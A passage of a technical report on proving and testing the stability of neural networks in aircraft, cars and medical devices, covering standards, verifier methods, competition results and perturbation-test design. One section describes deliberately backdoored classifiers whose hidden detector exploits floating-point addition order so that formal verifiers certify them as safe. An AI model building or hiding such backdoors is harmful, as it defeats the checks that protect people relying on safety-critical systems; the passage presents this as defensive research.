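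ISO/PAS 8800 has separate subclauses on testing AI components, on integrating and verifying the AI system, on virtual versus physical testing, and on metrics, measurements and threshold design. No heading covers converting a model or checking that two versions of it agree, so a manufacturer would have to fit that check into one of these activities.

The software part of ISO 26262 contains a closer precedent called back-to-back comparison, in which engineers give the same inputs to a design model and to the code made from it and compare the outputs. The standard recommends this method for its two lower safety integrity levels and highly recommends it for the two strictest. "Model" here means a design description, often a block diagram from which a tool generates code. The same test would suit a trained model and its inference model, but engineers would also have to choose how far the outputs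 may differ. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, with a section on adapting the software part.

The draft also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and other tools, which ISO 26262 already covers for conventional software. There, engineers assess whether a fault in a tool could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and how likely a later step is to prevent or detect that error. If a later step would very probably do so, the tool needs no qualification.

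A manufacturer can rely on a back-to-back comparison on the car's processor, instead of qualifying the model converter, only for errors that the test images trigger. The comparison would probably reveal that a converter handles the edges of images wrongly, since this affects almost every image. But it will miss an error that the test images never trigger, such as the clipping described earlier.

### The EU AI Act

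The EU's AI Act is a binding law that covers many industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. Several of its provisions relate to stability or numerical agreement without using those terms.

Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Sensor noise could count as an inconsistency in the environment, and a conversion error as a fault within the system, but the Article does not define how large a change in the output is acceptable. It lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A developer might therefore comply even if the model is unstable, provided an independent monitor contains its errors.

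The Article names one kind of input variation, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. Its cybersecurity provisions require measures against them where appropriate. Adversarial examples often differ very little from ordinary inputs, so a proof that the model is stable under all small changes would also cover adversarial changes of that size. Testing with random noise would not cover them, because the noise seldom matches the harmful pattern an attacker searches for.

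The Act requires the technical file to describe the hardware on which the system is intended to run and the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate it. An assessor can see from the file whether the two differ, but nothing in the list of required contents obliges the developer to show how any difference affects the outputs.

Article 15 does not apply directly to every safety-critical product. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it needs assessment by an independent body and either uses AI for a safety function or is itself an AI system. Cars and aircraft are on a separate list, and the EU is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for them under existing vehicle and aviation laws.

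An amending law has also postponed the high-risk requirements. An earlier overview by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gave August 2026 as their start date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

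The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in areas including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Work on robustness is at an early stage. In May 2025, the German standards body DIN recorded a project (*AI trustworthiness framework*) that combined accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of the planned standard EN 18229. The plan has since changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists Part 2 as transparency. DIN now has accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and DIN's entry for Part 5 lists no draft.

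That leaves about 16 months between the start of the project and the first date on which the high-risk requirements apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional and temporary procedure to speed up AI standards that lets a draft skip the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive result. The committee then deals with the enquiry's comments in the next version. If they use it for Part 5, a comment that its definition of stability is unclear might not affect the text until after publication.

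CEN and CENELEC published one standard for the Act in 2026, EN 18286 on quality management systems. It covers how a provider organises its work and would not settle how stable a model has to be. Developers currently have to look to international standards for that.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 is the main international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its parts differ in status, and Part 1 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2021) is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023, also as a technical report (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

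According to the certification company Nemko, Part 1 divides the methods into three groups. Statistical methods use mathematical models and probabilistic tests to assess behaviour under varying conditions. Formal methods use proofs that cover all inputs of a stated kind. Empirical methods rely on experiments, simulation and expert judgement. For a landing camera, a developer might measure the error rate over 10,000 noisy images, prove that small brightness changes cannot alter the result for one particular image, and fly the camera in haze while a pilot judges its output.

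Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods and is an international standard. According to its 2022 draft, a stability criterion establishes whether a property holds within a specific domain, and a set of examples such as a validation data set is not enough. The criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. A developer can ask either whether the variation stays below a threshold or how large the stable domain is.

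The draft distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property might be that a photograph correctly classified as a car is still classified as a car after any rotation within 5 degrees. A global property holds for all possible inputs. It is easier to state when each input has a physical meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are thousands of pixels. ISO/IEC also warns against applying a stability property to a chaotic system, where a small change in input should produce a large change in output.

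Part 3, on statistical methods, is not yet a standard. ISO/IEC circulated the draft, DIS 24029-3, in December 2025. In June 2026, a French page on the ISO/IEC site listed the final draft as awaiting formal approval, while the English page still listed the project at the end of the previous vote. The wording could still change slightly before publication.

The draft of Part 3 defines sensitivity as a separate property from stability, for outputs that may change within a certain range. A developer of a distance estimator would use sensitivity, because the draft's definition of stability allows no change in the output. In the 2022 draft of Part 2, stability instead means not responding to noise, and sensitivity means responding to an informative change. A developer who cites both parts has to say which meaning applies.

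Part 3 requires the developer to specify the expected perturbations and justify a threshold before the assessment. The assessment must consider each perturbation separately whenever possible, as well as meaningful combinations, such as low light with a dirty lens. The draft offers several kinds of measure. One compares performance in normal and disturbed conditions, and the drop must stay below the threshold. Another applies a known perturbation to each test input and counts how often the model fails. A third estimates the probability of a violation by searching for rare failures. Two more are based on separability and on the curvature of the output, but ISO/IEC advises using these only to compare models, not to assess a single model in absolute terms.

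When the developer counts failures, the draft compares the measured rate directly with the threshold, so the number of tests matters. If the threshold is 2%, a model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 19% chance of passing 100 independent tests with no more than one failure. ISO/IEC states that statistical methods of this kind are not sound, meaning that they can miss a failure, although they can explore the input space widely and provide counterexamples.

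In the clause on deployment, ISO/IEC notes that fitting a neural network to specific hardware can change its numerical accuracy or its technology stack, which can affect robustness. It recommends that developers use statistical methods to check that the change does not violate the thresholds from verification, including those for stability. The check is only a recommendation ("should"), but a developer who performs it is required ("shall") to take into account, where applicable, the changed arithmetic of each operator and the reordering of numerical expressions. The draft refers to the deployment clause of Part 2 for details of these transformations.

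This clause calls for checking whether the inference model still meets the limits that the trained model met, which is close to what this subject calls semantics preservation. It does not require numerical agreement, so the two models can both pass and still differ on many tests. For example, a developer might run 10,000 perturbation tests with a permitted failure rate of 2%, or 200 failures. If the trained model fails 100 tests and the inference model fails 180, both pass. The number of tests whose result changed could be anywhere from 80, if the inference model repeats all 100 original failures, to 280, if it repeats none. The two failure rates don't show how many changed, so it is worth comparing the results test by test.

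For a network whose weights stay fixed after deployment, the draft also requires the developer to regularly collect representative data and test the network on it against the same thresholds as before. Riskier applications require this more often. These tests can detect a gradual change in the input, which neither a stability proof nor a comparison between processors would reveal.

### Functional safety and space

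ISO/IEC TS 22440, a voluntary technical specification, will address functional safety and AI systems across industries. Portail Qualité listed the series as under development in July 2026, so developers cannot yet rely on it for a stability criterion or a tolerance.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which brings together the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations, published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024. The handbook is supporting material, not a standard. It covers all space software except criticality category A, which is software whose failure could have catastrophic consequences.

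ECSS says such guidance was necessary because its existing software requirements suit deterministic control algorithms rather than learning systems, so each project has had to define its own standards for machine learning. The handbook covers robustness to input variation separately from testing after post-training optimisation, which implies that a satellite's model needs testing again after pruning or quantisation. It also recommends a "safety cage", an architecture that keeps the machine-learning function within safe limits. A safety cage can contain a wrong output caused by noise or a conversion error, but it does not show that the model is stable.

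The table summarises the rules as of early October 2026. "Agreement" includes any check on the effects of changed hardware, software or arithmetic, even one that does not compare outputs one by one.

| Regime | Requirement or recommendation | Named method | Stability or agreement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quality-system regulation | Validate the design on representative product | Manufacturer's choice | Neither by name | Binding |
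| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Describe the device, validate performance, manage risk | Performance validation | Neither in Greenberg Traurig's summary | Draft guidance, not binding |
| Good machine learning practice | Test in clinically relevant conditions | Statistically sound test plans | Neither by name | Advisory |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Ensure repeatability and state minimum hardware | None | Neither by name, but both are relevant | Binding |
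| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Show that the automated driving system is safe | Audits and vehicle tests | Neither | Binding |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Control output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors | Component testing, system integration and verification | Neither in its headings | Voluntary specification |
| ISO 26262 | Control hazards from malfunctions | Back-to-back comparison, among others | Agreement, for conventional design models | Voluntary standard |
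| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None | Adversarial inputs only | Binding, with requirements from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness under the AI Act | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Planned standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Show that a stability criterion holds over a domain | Formal methods | Both | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Meet thresholds set in advance and check them again after deployment changes | Statistical methods | Both | Draft of a voluntary standard |
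| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety of AI systems | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Specification in development |
| ECSS handbook | Verify machine learning in space software, except category A | Tests for input variation and after optimisation | Both | Guidance |

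## Proofs that small input changes leave the output in bounds

Formal verification aims to prove that a model behaves acceptably for every input in a defined set, including inputs that no test would have tried. For stability, the set usually contains every input within a distance δ of one chosen input x, and the developer has to prove that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ  ⇒  f(x′) ∈ S

where S is the set of acceptable outputs. If the model estimates a distance, S might contain every value within ε of f(x), which gives EASA's stability formula. If it is a classifier, S contains the outputs in which the original class still has the highest score. When the digit reader answers "7", for example, the proof has to show that the score for "7" exceeds each of the other nine scores for every disturbed version of the image.

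A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It can prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the property) or stop without an answer, usually because it has run out of time. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier can prove every true property, given enough time. Running out of time is not evidence that the model is unstable, because the proof may be too long to finish in the time allowed.

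### How verifiers work

Most verifiers work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find its largest and smallest values.

Exact methods search through the combinations of states. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver tries out states and discards combinations that contradict the constraints. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) instead gives each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe its output h:

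h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. The search is complete in principle, but each undecided neuron doubles the number of combinations. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers discard most of these in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

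Bound propagation is faster. It works out a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neuron's inputs, layer by layer. The following network has one input and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x),  y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose that the original input is 0 and δ is 1, so x lies between −1 and 1, and that the output has to stay between −0.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives these bounds:

- x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
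- x lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are too wide to prove the requirement, although the network meets it. For negative x, h₂ is 0 and y is x + 1. For positive x, y is (x + 1) − x = 1. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second.

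Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. A split at 0 settles the left half but still leaves a range of 0 to 2 on the right, so the verifier splits the right half again.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

All three pieces now meet the requirement, which completes the proof. This method of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. Splitting input ranges works well when a network has only a few inputs. But a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers for images usually split on the states of neurons instead.

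Better bounds reduce the need for splits. Instead of a plain range, the verifier can keep a linear expression in x for each neuron. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so h₁ equals x + 1 throughout. The second neuron can be on or off, but two straight lines enclose its output for any slope α between 0 and 1:

αx ≤ h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2

Subtracting these from h₁ gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x

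With α = 0, the upper limit is 2, no better than before. With α = 1, y lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range, found without any split. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split again.

Lipschitz bounds limit how fast the output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs. A disturbance of at most δ then changes the output by at most Lδ. The simplest estimate of L multiplies together the greatest amplification of each layer, since a ReLU never enlarges a difference. For the two-neuron network this gives L = 2, whereas the steepest slope is really 1. Such overestimates multiply with depth. If the estimate is 2 for each of ten layers, but the network as a whole amplifies differences by only 1.2 per layer, the estimate is 1,024 and the true figure about 6.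 Developers can keep L small by limiting the amplification of each layer during training, often at some cost in accuracy.

In return, a single Lipschitz bound holds for every input. If none of the digit reader's scores changes faster than L = 10, and "7" leads by 0.6 as in the earlier example, the answer is stable for every δ below 0.03. The device could repeat this check for each image it receives.

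### What verifiers have proved

The best-known early example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that chooses turn advisories from a very large lookup table. Researchers trained small neural networks to replace the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes Reluplex as the first SMT solver designed specifically for deep neural networks. Reluplex's developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such properties cover wide ranges of the five inputs, not just small disturbances around one of them.

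These networks are now easy to verify. There are 45 of them, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Checking four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each makes 186 cases. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The verifiers proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases, not counting start-up time.

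EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods for certification in a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which reported in April 2023. According to EASA, the project addressed the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the work as applying to machine learning in general, with an emphasis on neural networks. Cofer (2023), who presented the project for Collins, said one goal was to propose formal methods as anticipated means of compliance for key objectives. EASA later said the project had identified formal methods as an efficient means of meeting certification objectives, but Issue 02 of the concept paper does not list them under its stability objective for the trained model.

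ForMuLA's practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Collins has also supplied the competition with three networks for this task, which have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 input values. Some cases test robustness by varying 2 to 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%. Others test monotonicity, meaning that shifting the inputs in one direction should never move the estimate the wrong way. A third group requires the estimate to stay in an expected range when the inputs stay in theirs. Seven verifiers solved all 62 cases, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Each counterexample gives the developer a specific input to investigate.

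The competition's main track had 3,373 cases and 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It combines linear bounds like those above with branch and bound. The table shows its results on seven groups of cases, run on a cloud computer with a graphics processor. Where the limits may vary within a group, the table gives the average.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
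|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | about 350 s | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
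| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall rate of 94% depends on the mix of cases, so it is not the chance of proving stability for a new model. Almost a third of the cases concern the tiny sentence classifiers, but the organisers of the CIFAR-100 group made it harder by removing images that a basic method could verify. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier handled all 18 VGG-16 cases, some of which disturb only a single pixel, but failed on 77 cases with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

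A set of image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify provides a better measure. Before selecting cases for the competition, the team ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5%. One of the networks classified 83.5% of the images in the standard CIFAR-10 test set correctly, and the verifier could prove 66.0% both correct and stable when each pixel value changed by at most 2/255 of its full range. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% proven. Developers therefore give up accuracy to get provable stability, and an aircraft or car manufacturer might not accept 57% accuracy to get a proof.

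Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers wrote it in about two months with an AI coding assistant. Another verifier, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method for them, but these cases would probably not expose a false claim because the organisers had removed any with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that another program can check as a long-term goal for verifiers. Without such proofs, an applicant who relies on a verifier would have to justify trusting the whole tool.

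### Why local proofs do not cover the operational design domain

A proof around one photograph is local, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines the term. It may not hold even for the next photograph from the same landing camera, which shows the runway slightly larger and in a different position. At the edge of a white marking, a pixel can change from black to white, a change of 255/255, which is far beyond a limit of 2/255. A developer could verify all 10,000 images in a test set, which might take up to 278 hours at 100 seconds each, and still have no proof about the images between them.

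The set of disturbances is also a poor match for real sensors. A limit on each pixel allows every pixel to change independently by the full amount. This permits patterns that no camera would produce, so a failed proof may concern a disturbance that never occurs. Yet the limit of 2/255 excludes ordinary changes, such as sunlight making every pixel brighter by 10/255. In the remaining-useful-life robustness cases, at most 16 of the 400 or more readings vary and the rest stay fixed, although real noise would affect all of them.

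Verifiers can handle realistic effects if the developer describes them with a few parameters. One group of competition cases tests whether a small camera movement changes the output of an indoor-scene classifier. The organisers calculated the range of values each pixel could take during the movement and gave these ranges to the verifiers. The best verifiers solved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than those a vibrating aircraft would cause.

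Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the model's input images. In a benchmark for aircraft taxiing, this generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. It generates the camera view from these four values, and the controller responds to that view. Nine verifiers solved all 60 cases. With only four inputs, splitting can cover a wide range of positions and headings. The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, so the developer also needs evidence that these include what the camera will capture. For example, if the generator cannot produce images with rain on the lens, the proof does not cover that condition.

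Researchers have also looked for larger regions to verify. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers conditions under which a network is likely to give a particular output and then tries to prove them. The resulting proofs can cover regions that fit the network better than a box around one image. A developer would still have to show how much of the ODD the regions cover.

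For models with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, a developer can divide the whole ODD into boxes and attempt a proof for each. For models that take camera images, local proofs can supplement tests at selected points in the ODD, but the developer still needs a criterion for covering the ODD.

### Proofs and the device's arithmetic

Most verifiers prove bounds on the output a network would produce in exact arithmetic. Carefully built verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but the device running the network may round differently, so its output can fall outside those bounds even when they are correct for exact arithmetic.

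The competition has also had to address this problem in its rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by less than a fixed tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted set and ran the network on that input in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the verifier received full points, but the result could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may still depend on numerical details.

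Two groups showed in 2021 that numerical errors can undermine a proof. Jia and Rinard exploited differences between the verifier's arithmetic and that of the running network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that this attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precisions. Zombori and colleagues built a network to exploit errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. Verifiers that rely only on bound propagation do not use such software, so this attack does not affect them.

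Szász and colleagues exploited the difference between the exact function and the running network. They took a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and added a backdoor, a hidden part that makes the network give wrong answers. A detector neuron activates the backdoor when it detects a property of the device's arithmetic. The neuron uses a number ω so large that adding 1 does not change it. In 32-bit arithmetic, ω is 2²⁴, or 16,777,216.

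The hardest detector to catch, Order3, adds 512 ones, then adds ω and subtracts ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the device starts with ω, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting ω leaves 0, which activates the backdoor. A verifier that adds from left to right computes a range containing only 512, so it reports that the backdoor can never activate.

The team ran the order-based backdoors in eight environments, each with one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. An active backdoor reduced accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. They then tested eight verifiers, one in three configurations, on the first 100 images of a standard test set.

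| Backdoor | Activated by | Where it activated | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A precision that the verifier does not use | In the intended precision (32-bit or 64-bit) | All |
| Order1 | Order of addition, with many orders that activate it | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order2 | Order of addition, with fewer such orders | 1 of 8 environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
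| Order3 | Order of addition, with very few such orders | None of the 8 | All |

On a GPU with the PyTorch library, changing the batch size was enough to switch the Order1 backdoor, which was active for single images and inactive for batches of ten. The four verifiers that caught Order2 (DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them) did so by accident. Szász and colleagues attribute their success to wider intervals or a difference in the order of addition, and prove that the underlying methods give no general guarantee.

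These networks were built deliberately, and the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces similar ones. In a normal network, the danger is mostly limited to inputs with a very small decision margin. But a developer who obtains a model from a supplier cannot assume that nobody has tampered with it, and a proof about the exact function would not reveal this kind of backdoor. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem.

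### Ways to extend a proof to the device

One remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the range 0.333 to 0.334. The resulting range always contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues prove that it also contains the value the device computes if the verifier uses the same precision as the device and adds the numbers in the same fixed order. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, this guarantee no longer holds. The verifier would then have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is computationally intractable in general. Outward rounding therefore suits a simple processor that runs a fixed program better than a GPU with proprietary libraries.

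The developer can instead allow for every order by proving a larger margin. For a sum of n products, a textbook bound limits the rounding error, whatever the order, to approximately

n · u · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, for 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to the nearest number. For a neuron with 576 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0034. Applied to the Order3 detector, the same formula gives an error of up to about 1,028, because the detector adds and subtracts such a large number. A verifier that used this bound could not exclude a result of 0 and would not have declared the network safe.

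To use this method, the developer propagates the errors of all neurons through the later layers to obtain a limit η on the error of each score. The proof must then show that the decision margin exceeds 2η for every disturbed input. If η is small, few proofs may fail because of this added requirement. But in a deep network, worst-case errors can grow from layer to layer, as a crude Lipschitz bound does, until no realistic margin exceeds 2η. The formula also does not cover Winograd algorithms, which compute the sum through different intermediate steps.

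Verifying the quantised network itself removes much of the difficulty. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 576 products cannot exceed about 9.4 million, while a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion. The device still rounds when it scales each sum back to 8 bits. If the developer knows the exact rounding rule, the verifier can include it, and the proof applies to the function the device computes. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic with a known rounding limit as a possible route to sound verification in practice.

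However, rounding makes the function a series of small steps, and the verifier has to enclose each step between its bounds. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers are extremely quantised, with weights that are mostly +1 or −1. No verifier proved any of the 45 cases. At least 36 cannot be proved, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to them, and the other nine remained undecided after eight minutes each. This result does not show how well verifiers would do on 8-bit networks, which have much finer steps.

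### Safety nets for functions that fit in a table

If a developer can list the correct output for every input, they can use a lookup table to catch the network's errors instead of proving that the network is right everywhere. The developer runs the network on every entry in the list and stores the entries it gets wrong in a small table. In service, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied this design, known as a safety net, for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones.

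Neural networks replace the lookup tables to save memory. The full ACAS X calculations produce hundreds of gigabytes of data, and even the ACAS Xu table, reduced by a factor of about 180, exceeds 2 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. In the best designs, with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table entries. Adding a small table to correct the remaining errors made the output correct for every entry, and the whole system was still almost a thousand times smaller than the original for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

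A more accurate network needs a smaller table, but even an inaccurate one gives correct outputs once the table covers its mistakes. If the developer runs the check with the inference model on the target platform, the results include the device's own rounding, so the check also avoids the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. This works only if the device returns the same answer each time for the same input, which a GPU may not do.

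The guarantee from Christensen and colleagues covers all the listed times and both systems, but only at the listed points, and a real aircraft's position will almost always fall between them. The system could round each measurement to the nearest listed point, but a small amount of sensor noise might then select a neighbouring point with a different advisory. The safety net doesn't prevent this, because it reproduces the original table, including any places where the table itself is unstable. An earlier version of the safety net covered the continuous ranges between the points, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and fixed aircraft speeds. It divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the lookup table.

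Size also limits the method. The complete ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the versions in the study, and at that size even a 3% error rate could produce a very large table. The method cannot be used with a camera, because nobody can list every possible image and its correct output.

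## Perturbation tests and statistical guarantees

Proofs cannot yet cover the whole ODD of a model that reads camera images, so most evidence of such a model's stability comes from tests. In a perturbation test, the developer runs the model on an input and on a slightly altered copy, then measures how much the output changes. Each test covers one altered input. Statistics can extend the results to untested inputs, but only if the tests represent the conditions in which the model operates.

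### Designing a test campaign

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, describes a six-step workflow from ISO/IEC 24029-1. The developer states the goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the model has met the goals. If it has not, the developer returns to whichever step was inadequate. The developer has to set the pass limits before running the tests, because a developer who has seen the results can pick a limit that the model passes.

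The plan starts from the sensor and the ODD. For a landing camera, it might include these disturbances:

| Disturbance | Cause | Simulation | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Heat and electronics in the sensor | Add a random value to each pixel | Repeated images of a fixed target, at noon and at dusk |
| Blur | Vibration or poor focus | Smear the image | Exposure time and measured vibration |
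| Offset | Drift in the sensor's zero level | Add the same value to every pixel | Calibration records and temperature tests |
| Quantisation of the signal | Conversion of light levels to whole numbers | Round each pixel to the sensor's steps | Number of bits the sensor delivers |
| Dropped samples | Lost pixels, lines or frames | Fill the gap as the real interface would | Fault records and interface specification |

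The sizes of different perturbations often depend on one another. Suppose vibration turns the camera at 2 degrees per second and each pixel covers 0.01 degrees. During a 5-millisecond exposure, the camera turns by 0.01 degrees, which blurs the image by one pixel. At dusk the camera may need 20 milliseconds, which blurs the image by four pixels. Dusk images are also noisier, so the developer has to test the larger blur and the larger noise together.

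Where the developer adds the disturbance also matters. Cameras usually sharpen and compress an image before the model receives it, and both steps change the noise. Noise that the developer adds to the finished image may therefore look quite different from noise that started in the sensor.

Some conditions are hard to turn into a test. One of MLEAP's examples is a network that helps a spacecraft land by recognising craters. Its ODD allows fewer than five halos on an image, covering at most half of it, but any number of streaks from gamma radiation, each less than two pixels wide and of any length. A developer can't sample from "any number" without first estimating how many streaks occur in service, for example from images taken on earlier missions.

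The MLEAP consortium recommends adding a type of noise only if there is a good argument that it exists in the real world. The usual method is to plot performance against the noise level. Where performance becomes inadequate, an expert judges whether example images are still realistic. This is practical, but it lets the expert dismiss the failures as unrealistic. It would be safer for the expert to judge a sample of noisy images before seeing the model's results.

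The developer then applies the disturbances to nominal conditions, edge cases, corner cases and singular points. Singular points need their own tests, as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks illustrate. One input is the angle to the other aircraft, which runs from −180 to 180 degrees. If an intruder directly behind moves by 0.2 degrees, the input can jump from 179.9 to −179.9. The consortium cites an analysis by Bak and Tran in which the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at this jump, a few seconds before a near collision. A test that simply added 0.2 to 179.9 would miss the problem, because it would give the network 180.1, a value it never receives in service.

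Some transformations should change the output in a known way, so they provide extra tests without new labels. If the developer mirrors an image of a runway, the estimated offset from the centreline should change sign. The transformed image must stay within the ODD. Turning the image upside down is not a useful test for a fixed camera, because the sky will never appear at the bottom of its picture.

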